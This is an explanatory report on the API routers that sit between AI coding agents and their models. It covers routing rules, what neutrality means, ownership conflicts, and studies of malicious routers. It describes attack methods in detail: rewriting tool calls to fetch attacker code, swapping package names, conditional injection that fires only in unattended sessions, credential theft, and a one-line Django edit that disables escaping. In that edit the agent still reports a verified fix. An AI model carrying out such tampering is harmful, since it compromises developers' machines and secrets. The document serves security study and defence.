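# Can AI agents trust the API routers between them and their models?

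## What is the routing layer of an AI agent, and what does the agent take on trust?

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model, carries out the actions that the model's replies call for, and sends back the results. The model usually runs on the servers of another company, called the provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Many agents send their requests through an API router, a service or program that forwards each request to a model and returns the answer. Some writers call it a gateway, relay, proxy or aggregator. The client is the software on the user's side that sends requests and carries out what comes back.

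In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) describe routers as proxies with full access to every message in unencrypted form. They also report that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that a reply reached the client unchanged. Of the 428 routers they tested, nine inserted malicious code. Because an agent may run a reply as a command, an altered reply can do more than mislead a reader, as it would with an ordinary chatbot.

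### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing build. The client sends that instruction in a request with standing instructions from the agent's maker, descriptions of the tools the model may use, and any file contents or command output from earlier steps. The client submits the current conversation with every request (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *VeriRouter*), so a router on the path receives the accumulated history each time.

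The client sends its request to the router over TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https, and that connection ends at the router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the router then checks the key it issued to the customer, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key, and forwards the request over a second TLS connection. The reply streams back the same way, and the router records how many tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) the exchange used.

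| Part of the path | Key in use | Who can read the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Client to router | The customer's router key | The client and the router |
| Inside the router | The router checks the customer's key and attaches a provider key | The router's operator |
| Router to provider | A provider key, from the operator's pool or from the customer | The router and the provider |

The last row has two cases because some routers let customers supply their own provider key, which is called "bring your own key" (BYOK). *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which traced how routers map customers onto provider accounts, lists the router's own keys and the customer's as alternatives at the same point in the path. With BYOK, the provider charges the customer's account instead of the router's. The first TLS connection still ends at the router, which now also handles the customer's provider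 key.

The router's operator can read the prompts, the tool descriptions, the output of every tool and the tool calls the model returns. If the agent has opened a file that contains a password, the operator can read that too.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write the reply to the developer's request as r = (x, c), where x is text for the developer to read and c is the part the client executes. In the failing-build example, c might be a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the tool is the shell and the argument is the command `npm install lodash`, which installs a JavaScript package. The client parses c, matches it to a tool, asks for approval if its settings require that, and runs the command with the developer's authority. It then sends the output back through the router in its next request.

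Exchanges involving tool calls make up a large part of the traffic. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* uses data from OpenRouter, a large commercial router. It reports that for one family of frontier models, about 55% of requests offered tools, the model used them in 83% of those cases, and 46% of completions ended in a tool call.

Some routers do more than forward requests. In the workflow that Yao and colleagues describe, the router first chooses which model will answer, then may rewrite the request before sending it on, adding hidden system instructions, retrieved passages or the formatting that a particular provider expects. Customers may want all of this, so a difference between what the client sent and what the model received doesn't prove misconduct. That makes misconduct harder to define and to detect.

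### Who runs the routers, and why people use them

OpenRouter is the best-known aggregator, a business that resells access to hundreds of models through one account. It charges a percentage on top of the model's own price, according to Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026), and has belonged to the payments company Stripe since November 2026. An organisation can instead install gateway software, such as LiteLLM or New API, on its own machines, store its provider keys there, and give its staff a single address to use. Companies such as Cloudflare and Portkey run gateways as a service.

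Resellers sell cheap access through marketplaces such as Taobao or give it away in online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a close reading of the paper by Liu and colleagues, notes that two open-source templates, one of them New API, account for most of the free routers in that study. The same program can serve a company's own staff or an anonymous seller's customers, so knowing which software a router runs tells a user little about who operates it.

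The providers sit behind all of these. Some are hosts, companies such as Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI that run models made by others. These are usually open-weight models, whose makers have published the trained parameters. Several hosts may offer the same model. Unless the customer fixes a choice, OpenRouter picks one by price and availability, so successive requests for the same model can go to different companies. 一色 (2026), in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, warns Japanese developers who might send business documents through OpenRouter that this can happen.

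A router lets developers use one key and pay one bill instead of having a contract with each provider, and it can send requests to another provider when one goes down. Developers can also try a new model by changing the model name in their code, which is largely why 一色 uses OpenRouter daily to translate the titles of research papers.

An aggregator that adds a fee to the provider's list price cannot undercut the provider on the same model, and 一色 points out that a customer who runs one model in volume may pay less under a direct contract. Aggregators save customers money by moving work to cheaper models or hosts. CNA's *Payments firm Stripe to buy marketplace OpenRouter in AI push* (2026), a Reuters story, attributed demand for routing tools to soaring AI bills. Resellers compete on token price, and they also reach customers in places where providers restrict direct access. Those customers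 may have no official route, so advice to "go direct" is of little use to them.

Adding a router takes almost no effort. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) observes that most agents let the user switch routes by setting one environment variable, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL` or `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. An environment variable is a named setting that programs read when they start. Crosley thinks this ease is why people add routers without really deciding to.

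### Routers behind routers

The address in that variable is only the first hop. Crosley relays an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a Taobao reseller. The reseller uses keys from a second-tier aggregator, which routes requests through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter sends them to the host that runs the model. All four hops have the full plaintext, but the client configures only the first and can't see the others. If one of them alters a reply, the honest routers between it and the client pass on the altered version because they have no original to compare it with.

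A careful first router does not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues found that a router behind it can overwrite information that the first router added to keep customers apart.

There is some evidence of this kind of hidden sharing in the reseller market. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements by Ji and colleagues across 39 reseller endpoints, which revealed shared access to upstream prompt caches, where providers store already processed text to save computation. Sellers that looked separate were apparently using common sources. The measurements do not establish who supplied whom, or how long the chains were.

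### How much traffic takes this route

The best traffic figures are the ones OpenRouter reports about itself. It handled about 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, 37% more than in September, and about 76% of them came from agent-related calls, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026). 一色 read 4.9 trillion tokens off the company's public chart for one week in September 2025 and 115 trillion for a week a year later. The figures of 200 or 300 trillion a month in papers from earlier in 2026 probably come from the same counter at earlier dates.

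This may still be a modest share of all use. Sun and colleagues cite an outside estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's monthly token consumption earlier, when its volume was lower. Token totals also make a service that gives some models away look bigger than it is. Two of the ten most-used models in 一色's September ranking were free.

The available numbers for gateway software count downloads and bookmarks, not the traffic through resellers. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that LiteLLM has roughly 40,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also report more than 240 million downloads of its packaged version, though automated systems can inflate that count by fetching the same package repeatedly. They report 25,400 stars for New API, while Luo and colleagues report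 more than 40,000.

Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that "roughly 88%" of mainstream agents use the BYOK configuration. But their survey counted applications that *permit* a router, and did not measure how many users have configured one. They took the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and judged that a custom endpoint made sense for 25 of them, the interactive agents and chat front ends. Of those 25, 23 (92%) accept the user's own key or a custom endpoint. They don't show how they got 88%, which would be 22 out of 25. The sample also comes from a router's own list of popular applications, which probably favours software that works with routers. It is safer to conclude only that a popular agent will usually accept a router if its user wants one.

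### An intermediary with permission

In an ordinary man-in-the-middle attack, someone gets between two parties without permission and must break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack the network route to read their messages. TLS is designed to prevent this. A router doesn't need to do any of these things, because the user entered its address and chose to send traffic through it. Fu and colleagues call this "authorized mediation". The TLS connections on either side of the router both work as designed, and stricter certificate checks would only confirm that the client had reached the intended router.

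Encrypting the whole message from client to provider would prevent the router from reading any of it, including the model name it needs to route the request.

The user authorised the router to read and forward traffic, but the same position also lets it rewrite that traffic, and the client cannot grant one ability without the other. Luo and colleagues call the result the response-path integrity gap. In their notation, exec(c) means that the client runs the tool call c, and auth_S(c) = 1 means that model S really produced c. On a direct connection, auth_S(c) = 1 holds without a check because nobody else is on the path. With a router in between, the client still runs c, but nothing checks that auth_S(c) = 1, so the client would also run any substitute c′ that fits the tool's expected format. The gap exists even when the router is honest, because the client could not tell if it stopped being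 honest.

Liu and colleagues tested this by sending rewritten tool calls through four real agent frameworks, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Crosley, none of them checked where a call had come from. Plain rewrites always arrived in a valid form. Liu and colleagues caution that this measures only delivery, because a permission prompt or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running commands) might still stop the command before it does harm.

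Luo and colleagues traced one rewrite from start to finish on a router they ran themselves. The task was a one-line fix in Django, a widely used web framework, and the client was Claude Code. In the model's code, one function returned `conditional_escape(value)`, which neutralises untrusted input before it reaches a web page. The router changed this to `mark_safe(value)`, which tells Django to skip that step and so lets an attacker plant a script in the page. Claude Code applied the edit, the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models they tried. The case doesn't show how often real routers do this, but it does show that such a change might leave few visible signs.

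Asking the developer to approve each action helps only to a limited extent. The prompt shows the command that arrived, so the developer can judge whether it looks reasonable but not whether the model wrote it. Fu and colleagues also say that most users of coding agents let them act without step-by-step confirmation, though they cite this from other work and did not measure it.

Tool calls are the most dangerous thing a client takes on trust. The client also assumes that its request reached the model without unwelcome changes, that the model it asked for is the one that answered, and that the token count on the bill is right. Yao and colleagues point out that when an answer is poor, the customer cannot tell a router's misconduct from a model's ordinary limitations. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said in Stripe's announcement of the purchase that developers need "a neutral layer"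 to manage many models, and OpenRouter promised its users that routing decisions would continue to follow their interests. The client software cannot check whether the router is neutral or whether OpenRouter keeps its promise.

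## What would it mean for a router to be neutral?

Router companies use the word "neutral" in at least two ways. When OpenRouter announced its sale to Stripe, it promised users "every model on equal footing", which is a promise to treat the companies that sell models fairly. It has also promised to route in the user's interest. These two promises can conflict, because a router that picks the best host for each request gives less business to the others. They are compatible only if "equal footing" means that all hosts compete under the same criteria.

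A customer whose agent runs commands needs something more basic, a router that handles each message as the customer agreed and does nothing else with it.

### Six properties

That agreement has six parts, and a router can keep some of them while breaking others.

| Property | Example of a breach | What the client could see |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives unchanged | The router adds hidden instructions or drops earlier messages | Nothing directly; an unexpectedly high input-token count may hint at added text |
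| The response returns unchanged | The router changes a package name in an install command | Only the altered version |
| The requested model answers | A cheaper model answers under the requested name | Little from one reply; many replies compared with the official API may show a difference |
| Data goes only where promised | The router stores prompts it promised to delete, or sends them to an unapproved host | Almost nothing |
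| Usage is counted correctly | The bill lists more tokens than the provider processed | Part of it; the client can count the text it sent and received, but not hidden text |
| The route follows the stated rule | The router favours a host that pays it while claiming to pick the cheapest | A pattern over many requests, if the rule is exact and the router names the hosts truthfully |

Good performance on one row is weak evidence about the others. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers from the customer's side. They did not measure whether the routers stored conversations, because a router can keep every prompt and still return correct answers. A router can also charge the listed price per token and still overbill by inflating the token count.

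A model's name isn't always enough to determine whether the right model answered. Hosts often quantize open-weight models, which means storing the parameters at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. OpenRouter warns that some heavily quantized versions perform worse than the same model on another host, and it lets customers filter hosts by precision. A customer who sets that filter and gets a lower precision has a clear complaint, but one who gave only the model's name probably doesn't.

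### Why "change nothing" is too strict

Few customers would want a router that changed nothing, though that would be the simplest way to define neutrality. A client that writes its requests in OpenAI's format, for example, needs a program to translate them before it can use an Anthropic model through Anthropic's own interface. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is acceptable, because a translation may rearrange a whole request without changing its meaning, while changing one letter in a package name can make the client install malware.

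Wu and colleagues count format conversion, cached responses and fallbacks that the user has accepted as normal operation. They also caution that a difference from the official API does not by itself show a breach of the service's terms, because the seller may have disclosed an added prompt or extra token overhead. Neutrality depends on whether the operator told the customer about the change beforehand and whether the customer accepted it.

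A router that falls back to another model can pass or fail this test. In an example from OpenRouter, a customer asks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lists GPT-5.4 mini as a backup. If Claude is unavailable, GPT-5.4 mini answers, the reply names it, and the customer pays its price. If the customer had listed no backup and the router had returned GPT-5.4 mini's answer under Claude's name, that would be model substitution.

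Caching needs the same care. With a prompt cache, the model still writes a new answer, but a response cache lets the router return an old one without running a model. That may suit a customer who asks the same factual question repeatedly, but it would ruin an experiment in which a researcher asks a model the same question a hundred times to see how much its answers vary.

A company might also set its gateway to remove passwords from outgoing prompts or to block dangerous commands in replies. Both filters change messages with the consent of the company that pays for the service, but the employee at the keyboard may not have agreed to them or even know about them. OpenRouter has a similar setting for automatic model selection. An account holder can save a choice of models and turn on "prevent overrides", and OpenRouter says the saved values then apply even if a request specifies something else.

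Defaults make consent harder to judge. OpenRouter's current *Provider Routing* documentation lists a `data_collection` field that defaults to "allow", so requests can go to hosts that may store data. A separate field restricts requests to hosts with Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts or responses after processing them. OpenRouter has disclosed the default, but a developer who started using the service by changing only a web address in a settings file may never have read about it.

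Disclosure also has to be specific. A term such as "we may optimise your requests" would cover both a harmless formatting instruction and a swapped model, and no customer could show that the router had broken it. Some breaches can be shown whatever the terms of service say. Wu and colleagues point out that a request can explicitly forbid tool calls, which gives a tester a definite rule to check replies against.

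### A formal definition and its limits

Xie and colleagues give exact definitions for two parts of neutrality, with the router's operator as the adversary. They wrote the definitions for AEGIS, a router design that handles plaintext only inside an enclave. An enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

Let *b* be the body of the request that the client submits and *b′* the body that the provider receives. Let *r* be the response that the provider returns and *r′* the response that the client accepts. A router is a *faithful relay* if

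Pr[ *b′* ≠ *b* or *r′* ≠ *r* ] ≤ negl(λ).

The operator has a negligible chance of changing the request on its way out or getting the client to accept a changed response, though it can still make a request fail. The security parameter λ roughly measures the strength of the cryptography, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², or 1 over any higher power of λ as λ grows.

The other definition concerns where the request can go. Let Δ be a fixed list of approved destinations, each consisting of a provider's hostname and a path on its server. A router has *destination authority* if

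Pr[ *b* reaches some *d* ∉ Δ in plaintext ] ≤ negl(λ).

AEGIS builds the list into the code inside the enclave. The operator can pick an entry by name but cannot supply an address of its own.

Together these definitions cover the first two rows of the table, at least for the body of each message. Even AEGIS has to change the headers, since it removes the customer's router key and attaches a provider key. The definitions cover the other four properties partly or not at all:

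- **Data.** Destination authority limits where the plaintext goes. It places no limit on what an approved provider stores afterwards, and the operator can still see message lengths, timing and token counts.
- **Model.** The name of the requested model travels in the body, so the operator cannot change it. But *r* is whatever the provider returned. If a host ran a cheaper model, *r′* = *r* would still hold. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest.
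- **Usage.** Neither definition mentions the bill, which the operator prepares outside the enclave. A client could compare the bill with any token count in the provider's unaltered response, but the definitions don't require the two to match.
- **Route.** The operator still chooses the account and the approved provider. Xie and colleagues say explicitly that they do not offer "full semantic routing integrity".

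Faithful relay also rules out format conversion, which makes it stricter than many customers would like. Xie and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that if the code in the enclave reshaped messages, a hardware certificate would prove only that the reshaping code had run, and the client would not know whether its exact request had arrived.

One could loosen the definition to *b′* = *T*(*b*), where *T* is a conversion the customer has approved. The customer would then have to trust or inspect *T*, and a program that translates among many providers' formats is much longer than one that copies bytes. A response cache meets neither definition, because the provider returns no new *r* to compare with.

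### How a router chooses the route

OpenRouter treats routing as two decisions, which model answers and which host runs it. By default, the customer chooses the model, and OpenRouter chooses the host from all those that offer the model and meet the conditions in the request.

OpenRouter used to publish an exact rule for choosing a host. According to its documentation from earlier in 2026, the router prioritized hosts without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then picked at random among the cheapest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price.

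Suppose three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which add up to about 1.36. Dividing each weight by that total gives the chance that a request goes to that host first: 73%, 18% and 8%. The customer pays about $1.35 per million tokens on average, compared with $2 if the router split requests evenly. If the $2 host has just had an outage and drops to the back of the queue, the chances become 90% for the $1 host and 10% for the $3 host.

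A customer could test whether a router follows such a rule. Out of 1,000 unrelated requests, about 735 should go to the cheapest host, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 30 either way. A count of 600 would need some explanation other than chance, such as an outage.

OpenRouter later stopped using this rule by default for requests that include tools, as many agent requests do. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* describes a step that reorders hosts for these requests by speed, by how often their tool calls are well formed, and by their scores on two benchmarks that OpenRouter runs itself. One consists of graduate-level science questions and the other simulates airline customer service. A host drops in the order if its score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline for that model.

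OpenRouter's test of tool calls checks their format. It counts an error if the arguments are not valid JSON (a standard data format), if the tool's name was not in the request, or if the arguments don't match the tool's declared structure. A host that replaced `lodash` with a malicious package would pass all three checks.

The current default no longer uses the inverse-square formula. As OpenRouter now describes it, the router compares hosts on several measurements from recent traffic:

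- the price customers really pay, after discounts for cached text
- the speed of the output and the wait before it starts
- how often the host turns requests away or fails
- whether its tool calls are well formed

The router picks a host at random, with most of the traffic going to hosts close to the best. Weaker hosts get a little so that the router can detect if they improve. Later requests in a conversation stay with the same host while its prompt cache is useful. The *Auto Exacto* page still describes the ordinary default as mainly price-weighted, so a customer who reads only that page will expect the old behaviour.

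The new method probably serves most customers better, since a cheap host that is slow or keeps failing can cost more in the end. But it is harder to check, because a customer can no longer work out what share each host should get. The *Provider Routing* page lists the measurements but not their weights, and the inputs change within minutes.

If a host fails, OpenRouter tries another unless the customer sets `allow_fallbacks` to false. Customers can also list backup models, which OpenRouter uses when the first model is down, hits a rate limit, cannot fit the full text, or flags the content. OpenRouter can therefore send the same prompt to a second company after the first has received it.

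Normally the router tries every host of the first model on that list before it moves to the next model. But if the customer sorts by speed and sets the `partition` option to "none", the router picks the fastest host across all the listed models and gives the first model no preference.

A customer who uses OpenRouter's Auto Router also lets it choose the model. According to OpenRouter, a small decision model rates each request, and a routing policy weighs that rating against current prices, the state of the cache and benchmark results. The policy then picks a model and a level of reasoning effort from those the customer's settings allow. Requiring that the requested model answer means little here, because the customer asked the router to choose, but we can still ask whether the router chose the way it said it would.

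Even this consent can become outdated. An earlier version of the Auto Router had a setting from 0 to 10 that traded quality against cost. OpenRouter now tells customers to use a different setting, and explains that requests with outdated settings still succeed but the current router ignores those settings. A developer who chose a value months ago would get no error and might reasonably believe that it still worked.

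### What a customer could check

The easiest way to check a route is to leave the router little choice. A customer can name one host and turn off fallbacks, so the request fails if that host is unavailable. Only some settings are firm, however. According to OpenRouter's documentation, a maximum price stops a request if no host meets it, while a preferred speed only moves slower hosts to the end of the list.

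Customers who let the router choose a model can ask it to explain the choice. If a request includes a particular header, OpenRouter returns the models it considered, the one it picked and the reason. This helps a developer find a mistaken setting, but a dishonest router could invent the explanation.

Better evidence comes from outside the router. Customers who supply their own provider key can check their provider account for the matching request and charge. OpenRouter also publishes its benchmark scores for each host, so a customer could send the same questions directly to one host and compare the scores. They would need to do this carefully, because OpenRouter's science test shuffles the answer options differently from the standard version.

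An organisation that runs its own gateway has to take less on trust. LiteLLM's *Router* also offers load balancing, retries and fallbacks, but the organisation can read the settings and the code. The organisation still has to trust the providers behind the gateway.

### Who gains from the choice

A router's fee affects which routes are profitable for it. According to Au's *Stripe buys OpenRouter, Nvidia buys Hugging Face*, OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what users spend on tokens. It therefore earns 5 cents per million tokens from a host that charges $1 and 15 cents from one that charges $3, so it would earn more in the short run by sending requests to expensive hosts. The old formula favored cheaper hosts, and customers could see that. A reseller that charges a fixed price also has an incentive to choose cheaper options, because substituting a cheaper model increases its margin.

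A router's owner can have conflicts of interest that don't show up in the router's prices. Stripe completed its purchase of OpenRouter on 10 November 2026, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). IT之家 reported the price as $7.5 to $8 billion. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* calls the router a "strategic control point" in the AI economy. When it announced the deal, Stripe said its customers included "the vast majority of companies developing and building with AI". Some of those companies presumably sell models through OpenRouter, so Stripe may earn payment fees from a host while its subsidiary decides how much traffic that host gets. That would give Stripe a motive to favour some hosts, but it isn't evidence that Stripe has done so.

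The chipmaker Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models, raises a similar problem. Hugging Face also runs Inference Providers, which gives developers a single interface to many hosts. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027, and US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which cites Reuters.

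The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to work through Hugging Face. The columnist Tobias Mann thinks such a promise leaves room for subtler steering, according to Diario TI's summary of his argument, *El control de Hugging Face*. Nvidia could give its own products better documentation, earlier compatibility or subsidised computing power while the platform stayed formally open. If a router then ranked hosts by speed, and models ran fastest on its owner's chips, the ranking would favour hosts that used those chips even though the router followed its published rule.

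Suppliers can also react to a change of owner. The Indian Express notes that in the week of Nvidia's announcement, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor in November. SpaceX had recently bought Cursor's maker, and OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract. A router could lose models in the same way, even if it treated the remaining ones fairly.

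## How often do routers alter commands or steal credentials?

A router that rewrites an agent's commands can take over the computer the agent runs on, and one that copies a password can use it weeks later. In what they call the first systematic study of these attacks, Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers and found that nine put malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen handled a planted key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, that somebody later used.

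### The attacks they looked for

Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks, payload injection and secret exfiltration, and two variants of payload injection.

In payload injection, the router changes a tool call after the model produces it. The tool's name and the format stay valid. In the paper's example, a shell command still downloads and runs an installer, but from an address the attacker controls.

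One variant, dependency-targeted injection, changes the name of a software package but not the address. The client then fetches the attacker's package from the usual public registry. Crosley notes that a filter that checks only the websites a command contacts would miss this, and that the bad package can stay on the machine and affect later sessions. In the other variant, conditional delivery, injection happens only in some sessions.

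In secret exfiltration, the router copies keys and passwords from the text it forwards without changing the messages. The customer finds out only if someone uses the stolen credentials, so the researchers planted their own, known as canaries, and waited to see whether anyone used them.

### How they tested each router

The researchers bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu, and Shopify-hosted shops. They collected 400 free routers from public communities. Most of the 428 came from Chinese-language marketplaces and groups.

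The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox. The agent worked through randomly selected tasks, some written by the researchers and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks lead a model to run shell commands, install packages and edit files, which gives a malicious router many opportunities to tamper.

The sandbox then ran every returned tool call while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, changes to files and unusual processes. This let them judge a command by what it did as well as how it looked. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

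The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled, so reformatting a call did not count. They said a router had "touched" an AWS canary key if the key passed through the router and later appeared in AWS activity.

### What they found

The table gives their counts, with the share of all 428 routers and an exact 95% confidence interval calculated from each count.

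| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) | Share of all 428 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 | 2.1% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| Handled an AWS canary that someone later used | 0 | 17 | 4.0% | 2.3% to 6.3% |
| Handled an Ethereum key that someone used to empty the wallet | 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% to 1.3% |

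Finding injection in nine of the 428 routers suggests that the true rate is roughly between 1% and 4%.

The figures for paid routers are much less certain. One of the 28 showed injection (3.6%), but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 18%, so the study cannot show whether injection is more or less common among paid routers than free ones. The zeros in the paid column are also weak evidence. If paid routers leaked AWS keys at the same rate as free ones, a sample of 28 would still show no leaks about 30% of the time.

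Both routers that injected code conditionally were free, and the table counts them among the eight in its first row. One injected code only after the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only when a session ran without human approval and the project was written in the programming languages Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues accept that other routers may have had conditions that their tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

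The credential counts could be too low or too high. They would miss a router that had stored a key but not yet used it. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that a used key does not prove that the operator of the tested router stole it. Another router further along the chain could have leaked the key, or an automated scanner could have picked it up from a compromised server. The customer loses the key in any of these cases, so the 17 routers are best read as unsafe routes, whether or not their operators stole the keys.

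Later accounts often drop this distinction. Fu and colleagues write that 18 of the routers "abuse in-transit credentials", counting the Ethereum case with the 17 AWS cases. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* quotes a post by Chaofan Shou, one of the paper's authors, saying that 26 routers were injecting malicious calls and stealing credentials. That number is evidently nine plus 17, which assumes that no router did both.

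Shou's post also mentions a client who lost $500,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. The study used a different wallet, which held less than $50.

### Why there is no rate for established routers

The confidence intervals account only for chance variation. They apply only to the kind of router that the researchers could buy from an anonymous seller or find in a public group. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services, and they did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, which they mention as background.

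Chinese developers call the kind of service sampled here a "transfer station", and ChinaTalk reports that customers can usually buy tokens through one at 10% of the original price. At that price, a seller who paid the provider's list price would lose money on every request, so it must have cheaper access, supply a cheaper model, or make money from the traffic in some other way. An established router that charges a fee on top of the list price has less need to do any of these things and has a reputation to protect.

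That is a reason to expect fewer attacks from established companies, though the 428 tests neither confirm nor contradict that expectation. *The Cost of Proxies* advises people who need a router to choose a branded service with a clear corporate identity. The advice is sensible, but it is based on incentives and legal accountability rather than test results, because the study has no branded group to compare with the anonymous sellers.

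Even within the cheap market, the interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 428 routers as independent. Most of the free ones run one of two open-source programs, and some may buy from the same upstream supplier. If three of the nine routers bought from the same malicious supplier, the sample would contain fewer than nine separate attackers.

The 2.1% is a share of routers, not of requests, so a free router with a handful of users counts as much as a large seller. *The Cost of Proxies* relays a survey, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which some Taobao sellers had more than 30,000 repeat purchases. OpenRouter would also count as one router, although Sun and colleagues cite its own figure of more than 10 million users. To estimate how many commands routers alter, we would need to know how much traffic each of the nine carried and how often it injected code.

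A clean result from a small sample is weak evidence of safety. Wu and colleagues later tested 20 other routers and confirmed no injection at any of them, but a sample of that size would give the same result about two times in three even if the true rate were 2.1%.

### What happened to a leaked key and some weak routers

Liu and colleagues also ran two studies of routers that rely on other people's access. A reseller needs provider accounts and can get access to them cheaply through keys or servers that others have failed to protect. The researchers left some keys and servers unprotected and monitored the resulting traffic.

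The researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Other people used the key to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. Their traffic included more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex, at least one of which contained several different credentials.

The researchers could not always tell who had used the key. A router operator might have added it to a pool for customers, someone without a router might have used it directly, or a chain of resellers might have passed it along. *The Cost of Proxies* attributes the use to a router operator, which is plausible given where the researchers posted the key, but they could not confirm this from the provider's logs. In any case, people were sending private work through an account whose owner they did not know.

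In the other study, the researchers set up decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, using three open-source relay programs that they left with known flaws or weak passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Many were probably automated scans, which any exposed server attracts.

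Some visitors added the decoys to working routes, and strangers' agents began sending requests through them. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and replies. The researchers counted 440 Codex sessions in that traffic, covering 398 projects or machines, and 99 different credentials.

The researchers running the decoy could have changed a command on its way to the agent in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, a setting known as "YOLO mode", so an attacker would not have needed to disguise a changed command. The researchers changed no commands and kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints (salted hashes).

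The decoy routers gave the researchers more power than the leaked key did, because replies pass through a router and its owner can alter them. The owner of a leaked key can see what other people do with the account, but the replies still come from the real provider.

An honest first router gives a customer little assurance if it fills its pool with whatever cheap access it can find. Its operator may forward every message faithfully and still send each session through an unknown third party.

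*The Cost of Proxies* treats the two studies as a measure of how likely a normal router is to become part of an attack. The studies cannot establish that probability, because nobody knows how many router operators saw the key or the decoys and left them alone. The 91% may not apply to all users of coding agents either, because it describes only people whose traffic ended up on an unprotected relay, and they may be less careful than others.

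Separate evidence suggests that people search for such relays on a large scale. GreyNoise, a security company that tracks internet scanning, set up an exposed AI system and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one campaign, attackers used two IP addresses to probe exposed AI servers tens of thousands of times. They sent simple questions, such as how many states the US has, to find out which model would answer. GreyNoise concluded that they were looking for misconfigured proxies that gave away paid access. It did not see what they did with any they found, but reselling the access through a router would be an obvious use.

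### How much harm one altered field can do

The sandbox tests were good at catching commands that contact an attacker's server or install an attacker's package. They were less suited to catching a small change in the code an agent writes, such as the one-line Django edit described earlier. Such an edit might run in the sandbox without opening a network connection or starting a strange process, and it would not meet the study's definition of malicious code.

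Luo and colleagues tested this subtler kind of change. They left out destructive commands and package swaps because they reasoned that a developer could see them. On their own router, they altered one part of the model's reply that the agent would carry out. They used five models from early 2026, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two open-weight ones.

| Benchmark | What the agent had to do | What counted as harm | Result with altered replies |
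|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Django | Fix real bugs in the Django web framework | The finished code failed a hidden security check | 69.0% of runs |
| APPS | Write short programs that solve set problems | A program that passed its public tests contained the weakness | 99.7% of passing programs |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Carry out simulated jobs in ten fields | The agent took an action chosen by the attacker | 89.1% of tasks |

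The three percentages have different denominators, and the first two need some unpacking.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. Luo and colleagues took 18 of its Django bugs and added a hidden check for a security flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser or bypass a login. Twelve of the 18 bugs had a place where a harmful edit would work reliably, which gave 60 planned runs across the five models. The reported 69.0% matches 40 out of 58 runs but no whole number of runs out of 60, so two runs probably dropped out. With unaltered replies, the code failed the hidden check 10.5% of the time, because models sometimes write insecure code on their own.

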